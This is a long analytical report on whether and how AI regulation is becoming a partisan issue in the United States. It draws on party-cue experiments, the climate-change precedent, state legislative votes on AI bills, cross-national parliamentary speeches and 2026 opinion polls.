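Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones studied institutions rather than individual opinions. In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), they observed that a small circle of officials, legislators and interested companies often controls a technical subject for years, partly by presenting it as a matter for experts that mostly brings benefits. People who lose arguments inside the circle have a reason to involve outsiders, so they describe the subject in moral or economic terms that matter to a wider public. They also look for courts, committees or state governments that might be more sympathetic. As attention rises and more people join in, policy that had barely changed for decades can change within a few years.

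Their main example was nuclear power. After the Second World War, the Atomic Energy Commission and a friendly congressional committee together controlled nuclear policy. From the late 1960s, dissenting scientists and environmental groups took their doubts about safety to licensing hearings, courts and state regulators. Congress broke up the commission in 1974 and abolished the committee in 1977. After 1978, American utilities ordered no new reactors for about three decades. Much of the change came before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979.

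On this account, debate over AI policy was likely to spread beyond specialists once enough people had something to gain from widening it. Opponents of data centres and parents worried about chatbots have since done much to widen it. But Baumgartner and Jones do not explain which party will take which side, or whether the parties will divide at all. An issue can spread beyond specialists and still have supporters and opponents in both parties, as the moratorium on state AI laws did in 2025. Something else has to set the parties against each other. *How new issues become polarized*, a study of AI policymaking in American states, reports that there was less room for cooperation partly because AI became tied to subjects already associated with one party.

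### How much party cues change minds

In 2013 Druckman, Erik Peterson and Rune Slothuus tested whether party cues can outweigh good arguments. They gave Americans arguments for and against either oil drilling or the DREAM Act, a bill to give legal status to some immigrants who arrived as children. They varied the strength of the arguments on each side and what participants learned about the parties. Some participants learned nothing about them, some that the parties disagreed but were fairly close, and some that they were far apart.

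When participants knew nothing of the parties' positions, or believed the parties were close, they tended to side with the stronger argument, whichever party it helped. When they believed the parties were far apart, they followed their own party even if its arguments were weak. They also judged its arguments more favourably and felt surer of their opinions. Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, count 26 versions of the survey, the smallest with 44 people. Groups that small can show a general pattern but not precisely how much persuasive force each argument lost.

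If the same thing happens with AI, party leaders can weaken the case for or against a safety law just by appearing bitterly divided over it. A careful report on biological risks would then persuade fewer people than it would have in 2023.

In a 2015 study of attitudes to fracking and carbon nanotubes, Toby Bolsen and Druckman tested a way of politicising a technical question without party labels. They told some participants that it is hard to know what to believe because people use science selectively to serve their own agendas. According to Pate and colleagues' summary, scientific information could raise support for the technologies, and politicised information could lower it. Warning people about politicised claims, correcting the claims, or encouraging people to be accurate all helped to restore support. In the AI debate, accusations of regulatory capture could create similar doubt. Someone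 who believes that laboratories exaggerate danger to win favourable rules has a reason to ignore their safety tests, regardless of the results.

Experiments like these may exaggerate the power of party cues, because participants read little more than a few sentences about an unfamiliar bill. Rasmus Skytte took 70 real news articles about political proposals, made a second version of each without the party cues, and showed them to 12,177 Americans. The cues had mostly modest effects on opinion, according to *Real News, Weak Party Cues*, PoliSciData's summary of his 2025 paper. Real articles contain more about the policy than an experimenter's summary, and their cues are often subtle or ambiguous.

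A single article is also limited exposure. Slothuus and Martin Bisgaard followed the same Danish voters through 2010 and 2011, when two large parties reversed their positions on welfare benefits. Each party's supporters moved towards its new position at once, by around 15 percentage points. This is better evidence than a laboratory experiment of what happens when a party actually changes its position and the change is widely known. But Denmark has many parties, with less hostility between them than in the United States. Together with Skytte's result, the study suggests that a single report of Trump's view on AI would change Republican opinion little, but that years of consistent statements could change it much more.

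*Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* (Tappin and McKay, 2026) reports two large experiments in which giving people information about a policy weakened the influence of party cues, but getting them to think harder did not. A 2014 experiment by Bolsen, Druckman and Fay Cook gives some support to the second finding. Pate and colleagues report that people moved towards their party's position on an energy law when they expected to have to justify their party loyalty, but that asking them to justify the opinion itself made no difference. Appeals to think carefully about AI may therefore achieve little if people don't know what a bill would require.

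Arguments can also persuade people despite an opposing cue from their own party. In a study published in 2023, Tappin, Adam Berinsky and Rand showed about 4,500 Americans messages on 24 policy issues. Some participants also learned that their party's leader, Trump or Biden, took the opposite position. The messages persuaded them about as much as they persuaded people who had not seen the cue. This result is hard to reconcile with the 2013 experiment. Tappin and his colleagues covered many more issues and used the names of real leaders, so their study is probably the better guide to ordinary politics. But Druckman and his colleagues told people that the parties as a whole were far apart, which may have a stronger effect than one leader's opinion.

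Robison's *Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times* reports three experiments in which people followed their party significantly less when they learned that lobbyists or campaign donors had shaped its position. The same effect is likely in AI policy, given how much the two super PAC networks spent in 2026. Republicans who hear that venture capitalists want to pre-empt state laws may discount the president's support for pre-emption, and Democrats who hear about Anthropic's $20 million may discount their own party's position.

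### Climate change as the main precedent

In the late 1990s, nearly half of Republicans and nearly half of Democrats told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008 the scientific evidence had become stronger, but the share had fallen to about two-fifths among Republicans while rising to about three-quarters among Democrats.

Party leaders had been moving apart on climate change during the same years. As a presidential candidate in 1988, George H. W. Bush promised to answer the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect". In 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that exempted developing countries, but the Clinton administration signed the Kyoto Protocol anyway, and Vice President Al Gore became the best-known advocate for action. Robert Brulle, Jason Carmichael and Craig Jenkins combined 74 American surveys from 2002 to 2010 to see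 what changed public concern. They found that politicians' statements and votes had a large effect, as did the state of the economy, while efforts to spread scientific information had very little effect.

On climate change, the cue that most influenced Republican voters may have come from Democrats. Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula examined decades of American news about climate change and found that Democratic politicians appeared in it far more often than Republican sceptics did. Republican voters became more doubtful after coverage that heavily featured Democrats, so they seem to have formed their views partly by seeing which side Democrats were on. A popular Democrat who made AI safety a personal cause could likewise make Republican voters more sceptical of it, even if no Republican leader argued against it.

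People cite the climate case because it went badly, so it is not a reliable forecast for AI. Ozone depletion was an equally technical problem, but the Senate ratified the treaty to protect the ozone layer by 83 votes to 0 in 1988, under a Republican president who had supported it. The leading American producer of the harmful chemicals had come to accept controls, partly because it expected to sell substitutes.

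AI resembles both cases in some ways. Its largest companies have asked for some limits, as the chemical producer did, but other investors are spending heavily to prevent them. Experts also disagree more about AI than climate scientists did about warming in the 1990s, so people can more easily pick an expert who suits them. But the economic costs of climate policy fell heavily on coal and oil regions that mostly vote Republican, while AI's effects on jobs and electricity bills are spread across voters of both parties.

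### When partisans agree about the facts

Party cues and identity-protective reasoning can both change what people believe about a risk. In 2023, Ruth Appel, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts tested whether agreement about the evidence would settle arguments over what social media companies should remove. They showed roughly 1,100 Americans false headlines, some that helped the participant's own party and some that helped the other, and asked whether each headline was accurate, whether the platform should remove it and whether removing it would be censorship.

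The researchers wanted to separate three possible causes of the partisan argument: people might disagree about which headlines were false, want to protect falsehoods that helped their side, or hold different principles about whether falsehoods should be removed. They found some evidence that Democrats protected falsehoods that helped their side, but the difference in principles was much clearer, and fact-checking would not have closed it. Among people who agreed that a headline was false, Republicans were half as likely as Democrats to want it removed and more than twice as likely to call removal censorship.

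People could likewise agree about what an AI model can do but disagree about whether government should have the power to block its release. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) provides tentative evidence of this. In surveys in 2022 and 2023, Republican and Democratic local officials differed less about AI's likely effects than about policies to deal with them. But content moderation directly involves free speech, on which the parties had already taken firm positions. A rule about testing models before release may not provoke such a settled disagreement over principle.

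### Experiments on AI itself

Almost nobody has run the obvious experiment, in which researchers would describe a rule for AI developers, tell some people that Democratic leaders support it and Republican leaders oppose it, tell others nothing about the parties, and compare their answers. The existing evidence comes from a handful of studies that test related questions.

The largest experiment does not involve political parties. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in the weeks before the 2024 American election. Some read a short speech by a fictitious politician that was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced about automation and AI. In a comparison group that read no speech, 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic speech raised support for intervention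 by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced speech raised it by 4, while the optimistic speech lowered it by 2.6.

Overall, the speeches did not polarise people further. Pessimistic speeches about jobs mostly affected people who had begun as optimists, and optimistic speeches mostly affected those who had begun as pessimists. This is the opposite of what one would expect from Kahan's nanotechnology experiment. Political ideology made no significant difference. However, the speeches did increase polarisation among people over 65 and among those whose work is most exposed to AI.

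Battiston and colleagues also asked people to choose among three petitions on the website Change.org or to sign none. In the comparison group, 45 per cent were willing to sign one. The optimistic speech reduced this by 3 percentage points and the balanced one by 3.5, while the pessimistic speech, in which a politician warned about lost jobs, had no significant effect. The researchers conclude that politicising AI reduces people's willingness to mobilise, which is too broad because only two of the three speeches significantly reduced it. Only about 3 per cent of all participants went on to sign a petition on the website. When the researchers surveyed 2,991 participants again about two months later, the effects on policy opinions had disappeared.

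Because the invented politician had no party, the study shows how people react to political argument about AI before they know which party is making it. Party labels could produce a different result, especially as people know so little about the subject. Fewer than a quarter of the comparison group knew that chatbots work by prediction. If Tappin and McKay are right that policy information weakens party cues, party leaders could sway opinion on AI more easily than on subjects the public knows better.

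In *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2024) named the parties as culprits rather than advocates. In June 2024 they told some of 4,451 Americans about deceptive uses of AI by Democratic candidates, others about such uses by Republican candidates, and a third group nothing. They then asked whether the development of powerful AI should stop immediately. Democrats became more favourable to a halt whichever party the researchers blamed, whereas identity-protective reasoning would suggest a stronger reaction when Republicans were to blame. In the group told nothing, 39 per cent of Republicans and 28 per cent of Democrats supported a halt, so at that time a ban was not a distinctively Democratic idea. In this study, what people had heard about AI raised support for restricting it, and party loyalty played little part.

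The Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that has campaigned against pre-emption, reversed the usual experiment by measuring how a candidate's position on AI affected support for the candidate. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed almost 6,200 Americans, many of them in five Republican states and Michigan. Each person considered a Democratic or Republican candidate with one AI policy, with the party and policy chosen at random. Both Trump and Harris voters were more favourable to candidates who would make AI companies liable for harm to children. Republicans nationally were roughly neutral towards candidates who would limit state regulation, but those in the six states were less favourable to them, most of all in Michigan and Louisiana. People are poor judges of what would change their vote, as Toscano and Stone acknowledge, so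 the direction of these answers is more reliable than their size.

The same survey asked people about statements on AI without saying who had made them. One was by the Republican senator Josh Hawley, who said AI was working against the working man, and 44 per cent agreed with it. Repeating the question with Hawley's name shown to half the participants would test the effect of party cues, by showing whether Democrats are less likely to agree when they know he made the argument.

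In an experiment with 2,142 Americans, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, found that a favourable description of AI's environmental effects reduced support for regulation. It made little difference whether the information came from a scientist or a journalist, though neither carries a party label. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,144 people in which a chatbot was 28 per cent less persuasive to those told it was biased against their party. This experiment was about trust in a chatbot rather than regulation, but human experts on AI could also become less persuasive if people suspect them of partisanship.

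Wang (2026) registered a trial on identity, *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, in which participants would reflect on their economic group, their cultural group or neither. They would then divide $100 among organisations that deal with different consequences of AI, and answer questions on policies such as job retraining. Data collection was due to finish on 1 November 2026, and the registry entry lists no results. With the planned 600 to 800 participants, the trial could reliably detect a difference between two groups only if it were at least about a quarter of a standard deviation. Battiston and colleagues found an effect about a quarter of that size on willingness to sign a petition. If Wang's trial finds no significant effects, modest ones could therefore still exist.

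Researchers cannot get the missing evidence by using language models in place of human participants. Pate and colleagues gave ten models the questions from four earlier studies of political reasoning, and none came close to reproducing how people had reacted. For now, the argument that AI will become partisan, as climate change did, is based mainly on experiments about other subjects.

Survey evidence is mixed on whether politicians could gain from making AI a partisan issue. Sophie Borwein and colleagues surveyed about 6,000 people in the United States and Canada and found four distinct sets of belief about what AI will do to workers and consumers. Dolan (2026), in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, reports that these beliefs already lined up with political preferences, which would give ambitious politicians a division to exploit. Battiston and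 colleagues see a moderate public that gives politicians little reason to make AI partisan. The two findings are compatible if people disagree about AI but do not yet feel strongly that their party requires them to.

### Whether campaigners should seek attention

This research bears on a disagreement among people who want stronger AI safety rules about whether to raise the issue's salience, meaning the amount of public attention it gets. Campaigners might do better to work quietly with officials and experts if attention brings party conflict, but if quiet work leaves them powerless against a rich industry, they need public support.

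In *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), the policy writer Anton Leicht argued against organising a mass movement. He wrote that useful safety policy changes with the technology, while a movement needs a simple and stable demand. A campaign for a pause at the level of GPT-4 would already have been unworkable. Road safety campaigners can count deaths and change tactics when the number stops falling, but nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction. He expected that a movement without such a measure would drift towards more popular grievances about jobs, the environment or technology companies in general.

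Leicht also feared damage to existing support. In his view, the Senate dropped the moratorium on state AI laws because politicians believed the opposition was spontaneous. If wealthy donors had visibly organised it, the moratorium's supporters could have dismissed it as manufactured. He also worried that extreme protesters might discredit moderate experts. He accepted that radicals can help moderates in some campaigns, but only if the public can tell the two apart, which is difficult when they share funders. He preferred narrow groups with their own members and causes, such as Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on child sexual abuse material.

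Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) makes the opposite case. It describes a protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 that drew at most a couple of hundred people, and argues that warnings about superintelligence will never attract large crowds on their own. Alex McCoy, who organises on the left for the campaign group Humans First, replies to Leicht that Congress will legislate on AI whatever safety experts do, and that the groups that take part will shape the result. The public ranks extinction last among its worries about AI, so people who fear extinction may need allies who care about jobs, surveillance or children. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests looking for them in unions, churches and town halls.

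McCoy's argument has become stronger since Leicht wrote, because AI and data centres are now an election issue and nobody can keep the subject quiet. If safety campaigners stay silent, voters will hear about AI from everyone else. Leicht himself told Transformer that he had no solution to the gap in understanding between insiders and the public.

The best answer to McCoy comes from the politics of climate change. A large movement needs famous advocates, and many of those available now are on the left. Senator Bernie Sanders met two leading writers on extinction risk in February 2026. If the public comes to see AI safety as his cause, Republicans may turn against it, as they turned against Al Gore's cause of climate change. The movement would then have more attention but lose half of the legislators it needs.

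An issue can draw attention without causing party conflict, though much of this quarrel treats the two as the same. The moratorium on state AI laws drew much attention in 2025, yet opposition to it came from both parties. Zaller's model suggests that this bipartisanship can last as long as voters hear the case for safety from leaders they regard as their own. Research on vaccines supports this. *Explaining Partisan Polarization in Vaccine Attitudes* reports that, among both Democrats and Republicans, correcting false claims reduced fear of vaccines only when the correction came from someone in the same party.

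That favours something like Leicht's narrow groups, provided some of them have real standing among conservatives. But groups with separate causes can accept separate settlements, a risk Leicht does not discuss. The White House framework of March 2026 offered one such settlement by leaving child safety, but not frontier development, to the states. A parents' group could reasonably accept that offer, and people worried about catastrophe would lose an ally.

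## Evidence from legislatures

Legislators' votes on AI rules show what the parties do, which surveys of their supporters don't measure. American states have the most useful record because they began to regulate particular uses of AI in 2019, before either national party had a settled position on the subject.

### What officials wanted before and after ChatGPT

In December 2021, about a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Robin Jacobson, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff invited 7,355 state legislators to answer a survey about AI. They received replies from 129 offices in 44 states and published the results in *How new issues become polarized*. Of those who replied, 96 per cent wanted AI to be managed carefully, and 65 per cent thought it better to start regulating at once than to wait. The parties did not differ significantly on when to regulate or on how dangerous AI is in general,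 but they did differ on how formal the rules should be and on some particular uses of AI.

| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| Would support a law on data privacy | 70% | 61% |
| Prefer formal regulation by government | 67% | 38% |
| Risks outweigh benefits: self-driving cars | 28% | 31% |
| Risks outweigh benefits: personalised recommendations | 53% | 48% |
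| Risks outweigh benefits: police use of AI | 51% | 18% |
| Risks outweigh benefits: autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |

Only 8 per cent of Republicans would have let companies regulate themselves, while 53 per cent thought government should monitor AI and offer incentives without formal rules. The parties differed most over police and military uses, areas where they had disagreed long before AI.

The researchers also looked for the underlying attitudes that best explained the answers to 12 of their questions. The most important ranged from enthusiasm for innovation to concern about ethics. It accounted for 54 per cent of the variation and was only weakly related to party. The next most important accounted for 21 per cent and was more closely related to party.

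The response rate of about 2 per cent is a serious weakness, because legislators interested in AI were probably the most likely to reply. The sample also contained only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so a real difference of ten percentage points between the parties could easily fail to reach statistical significance. The survey is therefore good evidence that the parties were not far apart on when to regulate, but weak evidence that they agreed.

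*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, a larger survey by Sophia Hatz and colleagues, covered 524 elected county, city and township officials in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and 504 in 2023, after it. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 75 to 84 per cent among Democrats and from 43 to 68 per cent among Republicans, which halved the gap between the parties from 32 points to 16. At least in that first year, more attention to AI brought the parties closer. The share of officials who expected AI's effects up to 2100 to be negative overall also rose, from 35 to 55 per cent.

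Democratic and Republican officials expected much the same effects from AI, but Democrats were keener on most of the remedies. Part of that gap has little to do with AI, because the remedies included higher corporate taxes, stronger antitrust rules and a universal basic income, which the parties would have disagreed about anyway. Regulation to ensure that AI systems in use are safe, robust and fair is closer to the present debate. Among all the officials, 72 per cent supported it, though more Democrats than Republicans did. Most of the officials did not expect to make any decisions about AI in the next few years, so they could favour regulation without having to write it or defend it to local businesses.

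### What set the parties against each other

Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff studied how legislators handled AI laws that Idaho, Illinois and Colorado passed between 2019 and 2022. They reviewed the bills' histories, hearings and debates, and compared the votes. They concluded that four things can turn a new issue into a party dispute: how supporters define the problem, what kind of rule they propose, who campaigns for and against it, and which established policy area it falls into.

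Idaho's 2019 bill shows how much the definition of the problem can matter. It concerned algorithms that assess the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. Supporters first argued that the algorithms could be racially biased, and the bill required proof that they were not. One legislator denied any such bias. Mark Manweiler, who represented the state's defence lawyers, also opposed the bill. He called biased algorithms a theoretical problem and said the existing bail system, which the algorithms might help to replace, was already unfair to people without money.

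The bill's Republican sponsor, Greg Chaney, then switched to arguing that the public should at least be able to inspect the algorithms, because nobody could tell how much weight they gave to each fact about a defendant. Legislators removed the requirement to prove an absence of bias but kept the requirement to open the algorithms to inspection, with no exception for trade secrets. The Republican-dominated legislature passed the bill unanimously. The original supporters gave up a good deal in the compromise, since Idaho's law lets people discover a biased algorithm but does not forbid one.

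In Illinois, Republican support varied with the kind of rule. In 2019, both parties supported a law requiring employers to tell job applicants and get their consent before using AI to assess video interviews. Two years later, a new bill required employers to report applicants' race and ethnicity to the state if they relied on AI alone to decide whom to interview in person. The bill had no means of enforcement, and one Republican, Representative Wheeler, defended it as just "dipping our toe in the water". Even so, a small group of Republicans in each chamber voted against it, some because they thought reporting would burden small businesses.

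The earlier agreement in Illinois may have been shallower than it looked. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff suggest that Democrats accepted a weak rule as a first step towards a strong one, while Republicans accepted it because it implied approval of AI in hiring and might prevent stricter rules. A Democratic representative had warned that notifying applicants would help employers justify using AI without doing anything about discrimination. If each party votes for a bill because it expects the other's hopes to fail, that vote is a poor guide to how the parties will vote on later bills.

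Colorado passed AI laws in 2021 and 2022 with very different votes. The 2021 law required insurers to test whether their use of data and algorithms discriminated unfairly and to report the results. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed the bill or asked for large changes. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it, and no academics testified. The bill passed on a party-line vote. The 2022 law was in some ways stricter, since it temporarily barred police forces and public schools from acquiring more facial recognition tools. Yet some of the Republicans who had spoken against the insurance bill voted for the 2022 bill.

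Six academics gave evidence on the facial recognition bill, all in favour of the restrictions. Only two witnesses opposed it, one from a security industry association and one from Clearview AI, a young company with little experience of lobbying. The technology's users did not unite behind the companies that made it, and the association of police chiefs supported a pause. In Idaho, businesses also did not unite against regulation. The trade body for companies that insure bail bonds helped to draft the bill there, because algorithms that led to more defendants being released without bail threatened its members' income. Republican legislators tended to listen to business, which could lead them to vote for regulation when AI threatened an established industry.

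### Choosing the policy area

AI is used in insurance, policing, schools and hospitals, so a bill about it can often fit more than one policy area. Each area has its own committees, lobbyists and familiar disputes. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff use the term "subsystem shopping" for choosing the area where a proposal will be best received. In Colorado, supporters of the facial recognition bill combined police and schools, which kept the debate from becoming another argument about crime. In Idaho, a civil liberties campaigner told legislators about a lawsuit over an algorithm the state had used in decisions about Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Some of the bill's opponents became interested because it now seemed to be about government software in general.

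People who want rules for frontier models have a similar choice. They could present compulsory tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons as consumer protection, which often sets Democrats against Republicans who worry about burdens on business, or as national security, where Republicans are more comfortable with a strong state. The committees, witnesses and likely objections would be different even if the tests were identical.

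This account is plausible, but four cases cannot show which of the four triggers mattered most. Colorado's two bills differed in the problem they addressed, their witnesses, their policy area and whether they restricted private companies or public bodies. Any of those differences could explain the votes. The researchers acknowledge that they studied only bills that became law. This excluded bills that died because the parties could not agree, so agreement probably looks more common than it was. The researchers expected opportunities for cooperation to become rarer as AI companies learned to lobby, and by 2026 those companies and their investors were funding super PACs.

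### Votes and sponsors

A study of many more votes suggests that the early agreement was already weakening by 2022. In *Making AI Policy*, a Niskanen Center interview, the political scientist Chinnu Parinandi explains that his team looked for recorded votes on 181 state AI bills from 2018 to 2022 and found 32 final votes. On average, the earliest of these divided the parties less than votes on other subjects did, but by 2022 the AI votes were more divisive than the others.

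The gap between the parties depended on the kind of bill. On bills to protect consumers from AI, for example from discrimination, the study estimated that a Democrat was almost certain to vote yes and a Republican about 84 per cent likely to. On other AI bills, many of which promoted economic growth, it found no clear difference between the parties. Republican support was therefore high even on consumer protection bills, though bills that reach a final vote usually pass. Parinandi himself calls the study dated because it ended in 2022.

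Brookings' *How different states are approaching AI* counted 260 AI measures introduced in 2025, of which Democrats introduced 173, Republicans 84, and members of both parties together three. According to PYMNTS' report on the same analysis, bills against child abuse material and sexual images made without consent often attracted support from both parties, while bills with other aims showed a clear partisan divide.

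Sponsorship can make the parties look further apart than they are, because members who did not sponsor a bill may still vote for it. But it does show which members want to spend time on the subject, and in 2025 they were mostly Democrats.

Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues (2025), in *State Technology Policy Report 2025*, found that the parties' priorities for technology law were diverging. Democratic legislators prioritised privacy, taxes and antitrust, while Republicans prioritised children's online safety, data centres and cryptocurrency. States passed 159 AI laws that year, but all of the dozens of broad bills against algorithmic discrimination failed. Brennen and colleagues attribute this partly to the Trump administration's hostility to diversity programmes. States turned instead to transparency and to rules for companion chatbots. In 2019, Idaho's legislators had similarly given up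 a rule on bias to get one on transparency.

The Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus* gives a more hopeful account of the state record. It examines 276 AI laws that states enacted between 2023 and 2025 and finds a growing consensus in favour of transparency, safety and accountability. This finding helps the institute's case against federal pre-emption because it counters the complaint that every state is regulating AI differently. But only 33 of the 276 laws regulate the companies that develop or deploy AI, and those came from 12 states, few of them Republican. The agreement is therefore widest on the laws that require least of AI companies. The sample also excludes every bill that failed, including the ones on discrimination.

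### Three laws on frontier models

None of the early state laws dealt with catastrophic risks from frontier models. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that do, and the votes did not simply follow party lines.

California's legislature voted on two very different versions of SB 53, which makes its votes easy to misread. The state Senate passed the bill by 37 votes to 0 in May 2025, and the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists all ten Republican senators among those in favour. That version dealt with a public computing cluster and protection for whistleblowers at AI companies. The bill's author had added duties for AI developers by July, when the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed it in *SB 53* (2025). The Assembly then removed one of those duties, a yearly audit by an outside firm from 2030, as the successive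 versions in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show. The final law requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and send the state summaries of some of their risk assessments.

Support narrowed once the bill placed duties on developers. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records votes of 59 to 7 in the Assembly and 29 to 8 in the Senate that September. At least five of the eight senators who voted no had voted for the May version, since only three senators had missed that vote. In the Assembly, FastDemocracy lists four of the 20 Republicans as voting for the bill. The other 16 voted against it or did not vote, which has much the same effect in California because a bill needs a majority of all members. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, accurately called the vote bipartisan, but Republicans cast only a small share of the votes in favour.

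New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, also with votes from both parties. Brennen and colleagues suggest that the attempt in Congress to stop states from enforcing AI laws spurred several Democratic states to pass strong laws, including the RAISE Act. That can only partly explain the act, because Alex Bores introduced it two months before the House of Representatives adopted the moratorium.

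The passage of Illinois's SB 315 is the strongest evidence against a simple party divide. The bill goes further than the California law by requiring large developers to pay for an independent safety audit every year from 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) lists fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Broadband Breakfast's *Illinois Clears Landmark AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that the bill passed the House by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5 in May 2026. Democrats held 78 seats in the House and 40 in the Senate, so at least 32 Republican representatives and 12 Republican senators voted for it, five months after a Republican president ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

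Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff found that stricter rules tend to divide the parties, so Illinois should have had more Republican opposition than California, but it had less. Timing may explain some of the difference. By May 2026 large developers already had to publish safety plans in California and would soon have to in New York, so the audits were the main new burden. Public concern about AI had also grown. A catastrophe caused by AI is also a new kind of problem, unlike racial discrimination, which the parties have long disagreed about, but that was just as true in California.

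Republicans were also in the minority in all three legislatures, which makes these votes less informative than they look. They could not have stopped the bills on their own, so their yes votes did not change the outcome for the industry. The party in control also decides which bills come to a vote. Republican legislators have shown that they will support a frontier safety law when Democrats bring one to a vote. A better test would be whether a Republican-controlled legislature passes one.

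### Parliaments in other countries

The largest study of legislatures outside the American states, Chueri and Törnberg's *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), concerns AI's effects on work, not its catastrophic risks. It covers 1.5 million speeches made in 33 national parliaments, including the US Congress, between January 2023 and April 2026. A multilingual keyword search found 19,411 speeches that might be about AI. A language model then identified 5,317 that connected AI or automation with work, and recorded whether each speaker described a threat or an opportunity and what the speaker wanted done. A human coder checked 538 speeches and agreed with the model about relevance in 97.8 per cent of them.

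Of the responses speakers proposed, 55.2 per cent were about investing in AI and encouraging people to adopt it. Regulation or restriction accounted for 21.8 per cent, training for 20.6 per cent, and compensation for people who lose out for only 2.3 per cent. Parties of different kinds gave AI similar amounts of attention but described it very differently.

| Party family | What AI means for work | Most common response |
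|---|---|---|
| Radical left | A threat, in about nine speeches in ten | Regulation |
| Greens | More often a threat | Regulation and enablement about equally |
| Social democrats | Threat and opportunity about equally | Enablement |
| Liberals, Christian democrats, conservatives, radical right | An opportunity, in 80 to 86 per cent of speeches | Enablement |

Parties line up from left to right in much the same order as in the United States, so the American division is not just a product of Trump or of super PAC money. But the division is lopsided, since in most countries the large parties of the centre-left and the right both want more AI, and the smaller parties to their left make most of the arguments for restraint. Workers whose jobs are exposed to automation are more likely to vote for the radical right, yet its politicians talk about AI much as conservatives do, stressing national strength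 and the danger of falling behind. These speeches contain little of the American populists' opposition to AI on behalf of workers.

The largest share of the discussion of regulation in these debates, 36 per cent, concerned copyright and the protection of creative workers and the media, and 27 per cent concerned safeguards against job losses. A party that wants to protect musicians from AI may have no view on testing frontier models, so the table cannot show how these parliaments would divide over a law like California's. Politicians who call for regulation in speeches also may not vote for it.

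Chueri and Törnberg also compared governing and opposition parties, controlling for party family, country and year. Governing parties more often called AI an opportunity and wanted to promote it, while opposition parties more often called it a threat and wanted to regulate it. The difference was smaller than that between left and right, and the comparison cannot prove that taking office changes a party's position. Still, it plausibly could, because ministers, unlike opposition politicians, are judged on economic growth. If American parties behave the same way, some of the Republican enthusiasm for AI since 2025 comes from holding the White House, and a future Democratic president would have similar reasons to be enthusiastic.

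## Evidence from opinion surveys

Republican politicians have become more enthusiastic about AI since 2025. Whether their voters agree with them depends on what pollsters ask, and a single American survey can make the public look either united or divided. One example is the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), which reports a survey of 1,330 adults conducted in February and March.

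One question was whether the government had done too much, too little or about the right amount to regulate AI. Majorities of both parties answered "too little", though the share was 24 points higher among Democrats (77 per cent) than Republicans (53 per cent). Only 8 per cent of all respondents said "too much". Even among people who expected AI's effects on the country to be very positive, 43 per cent thought the government had done too little.

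The pollsters also asked whether Kamala Harris would have done a better job than Donald Trump in eight policy areas. On AI regulation, 73 per cent of Democrats and 8 per cent of Republicans said she would have. This 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight. The gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy were 75 or 76 points. AI regulation also had the largest share of people, 24 per cent, who thought the two would have done about the same.

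The first question is mostly about policy, and the second is mostly about two politicians whom people had voted for or against little more than a year earlier. The answers are only loosely connected. Among Republicans, 53 per cent thought the government had done too little to regulate AI and 8 per cent preferred Harris on AI, so at least 45 per cent wanted more regulation without thinking that Harris would have done better.

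Party feeling could also affect answers to the first question. In early 2026 "the government" meant Trump's government, so some Democrats may have said it had done too little partly because they disliked him. The parties' real difference over regulation could be smaller than 24 points.

### Six questions from one month

Pollsters ran at least four surveys between 13 and 28 September 2026, just after Amodei called for a slowdown. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a Politico poll of 2,064 adults, run by the London firm Public First (not the super PAC network of the same name). Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) describes a poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a research centre the Associated Press runs with the University of Chicago's NORC. *Trump and AI* (2026) gives the answers of 1,007 likely voters. YouGov's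 *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports how serious people thought the risks were.

| Answer | Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety matters more than innovation in AI | *Trump and AI* | 80% | 73% | 7 |
| At least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | Politico | 70% | 60% | 10 |
| AI is good enough, so pause development to reduce risks | Politico | 58% | 44% | 14 |
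| AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| AI's risks are very serious | YouGov | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| Disapprove of Trump's handling of AI policy | *Trump and AI* | 86% | 18% | 68 |

Politico's figures are for people who voted for Harris or Trump in 2024, not for Democrats and Republicans. Some of the party samples contain only a few hundred people, so a gap of 7 points may not really be smaller than one of 10. But the last gap is much larger than the others, and it is the only one from a question that names a politician.

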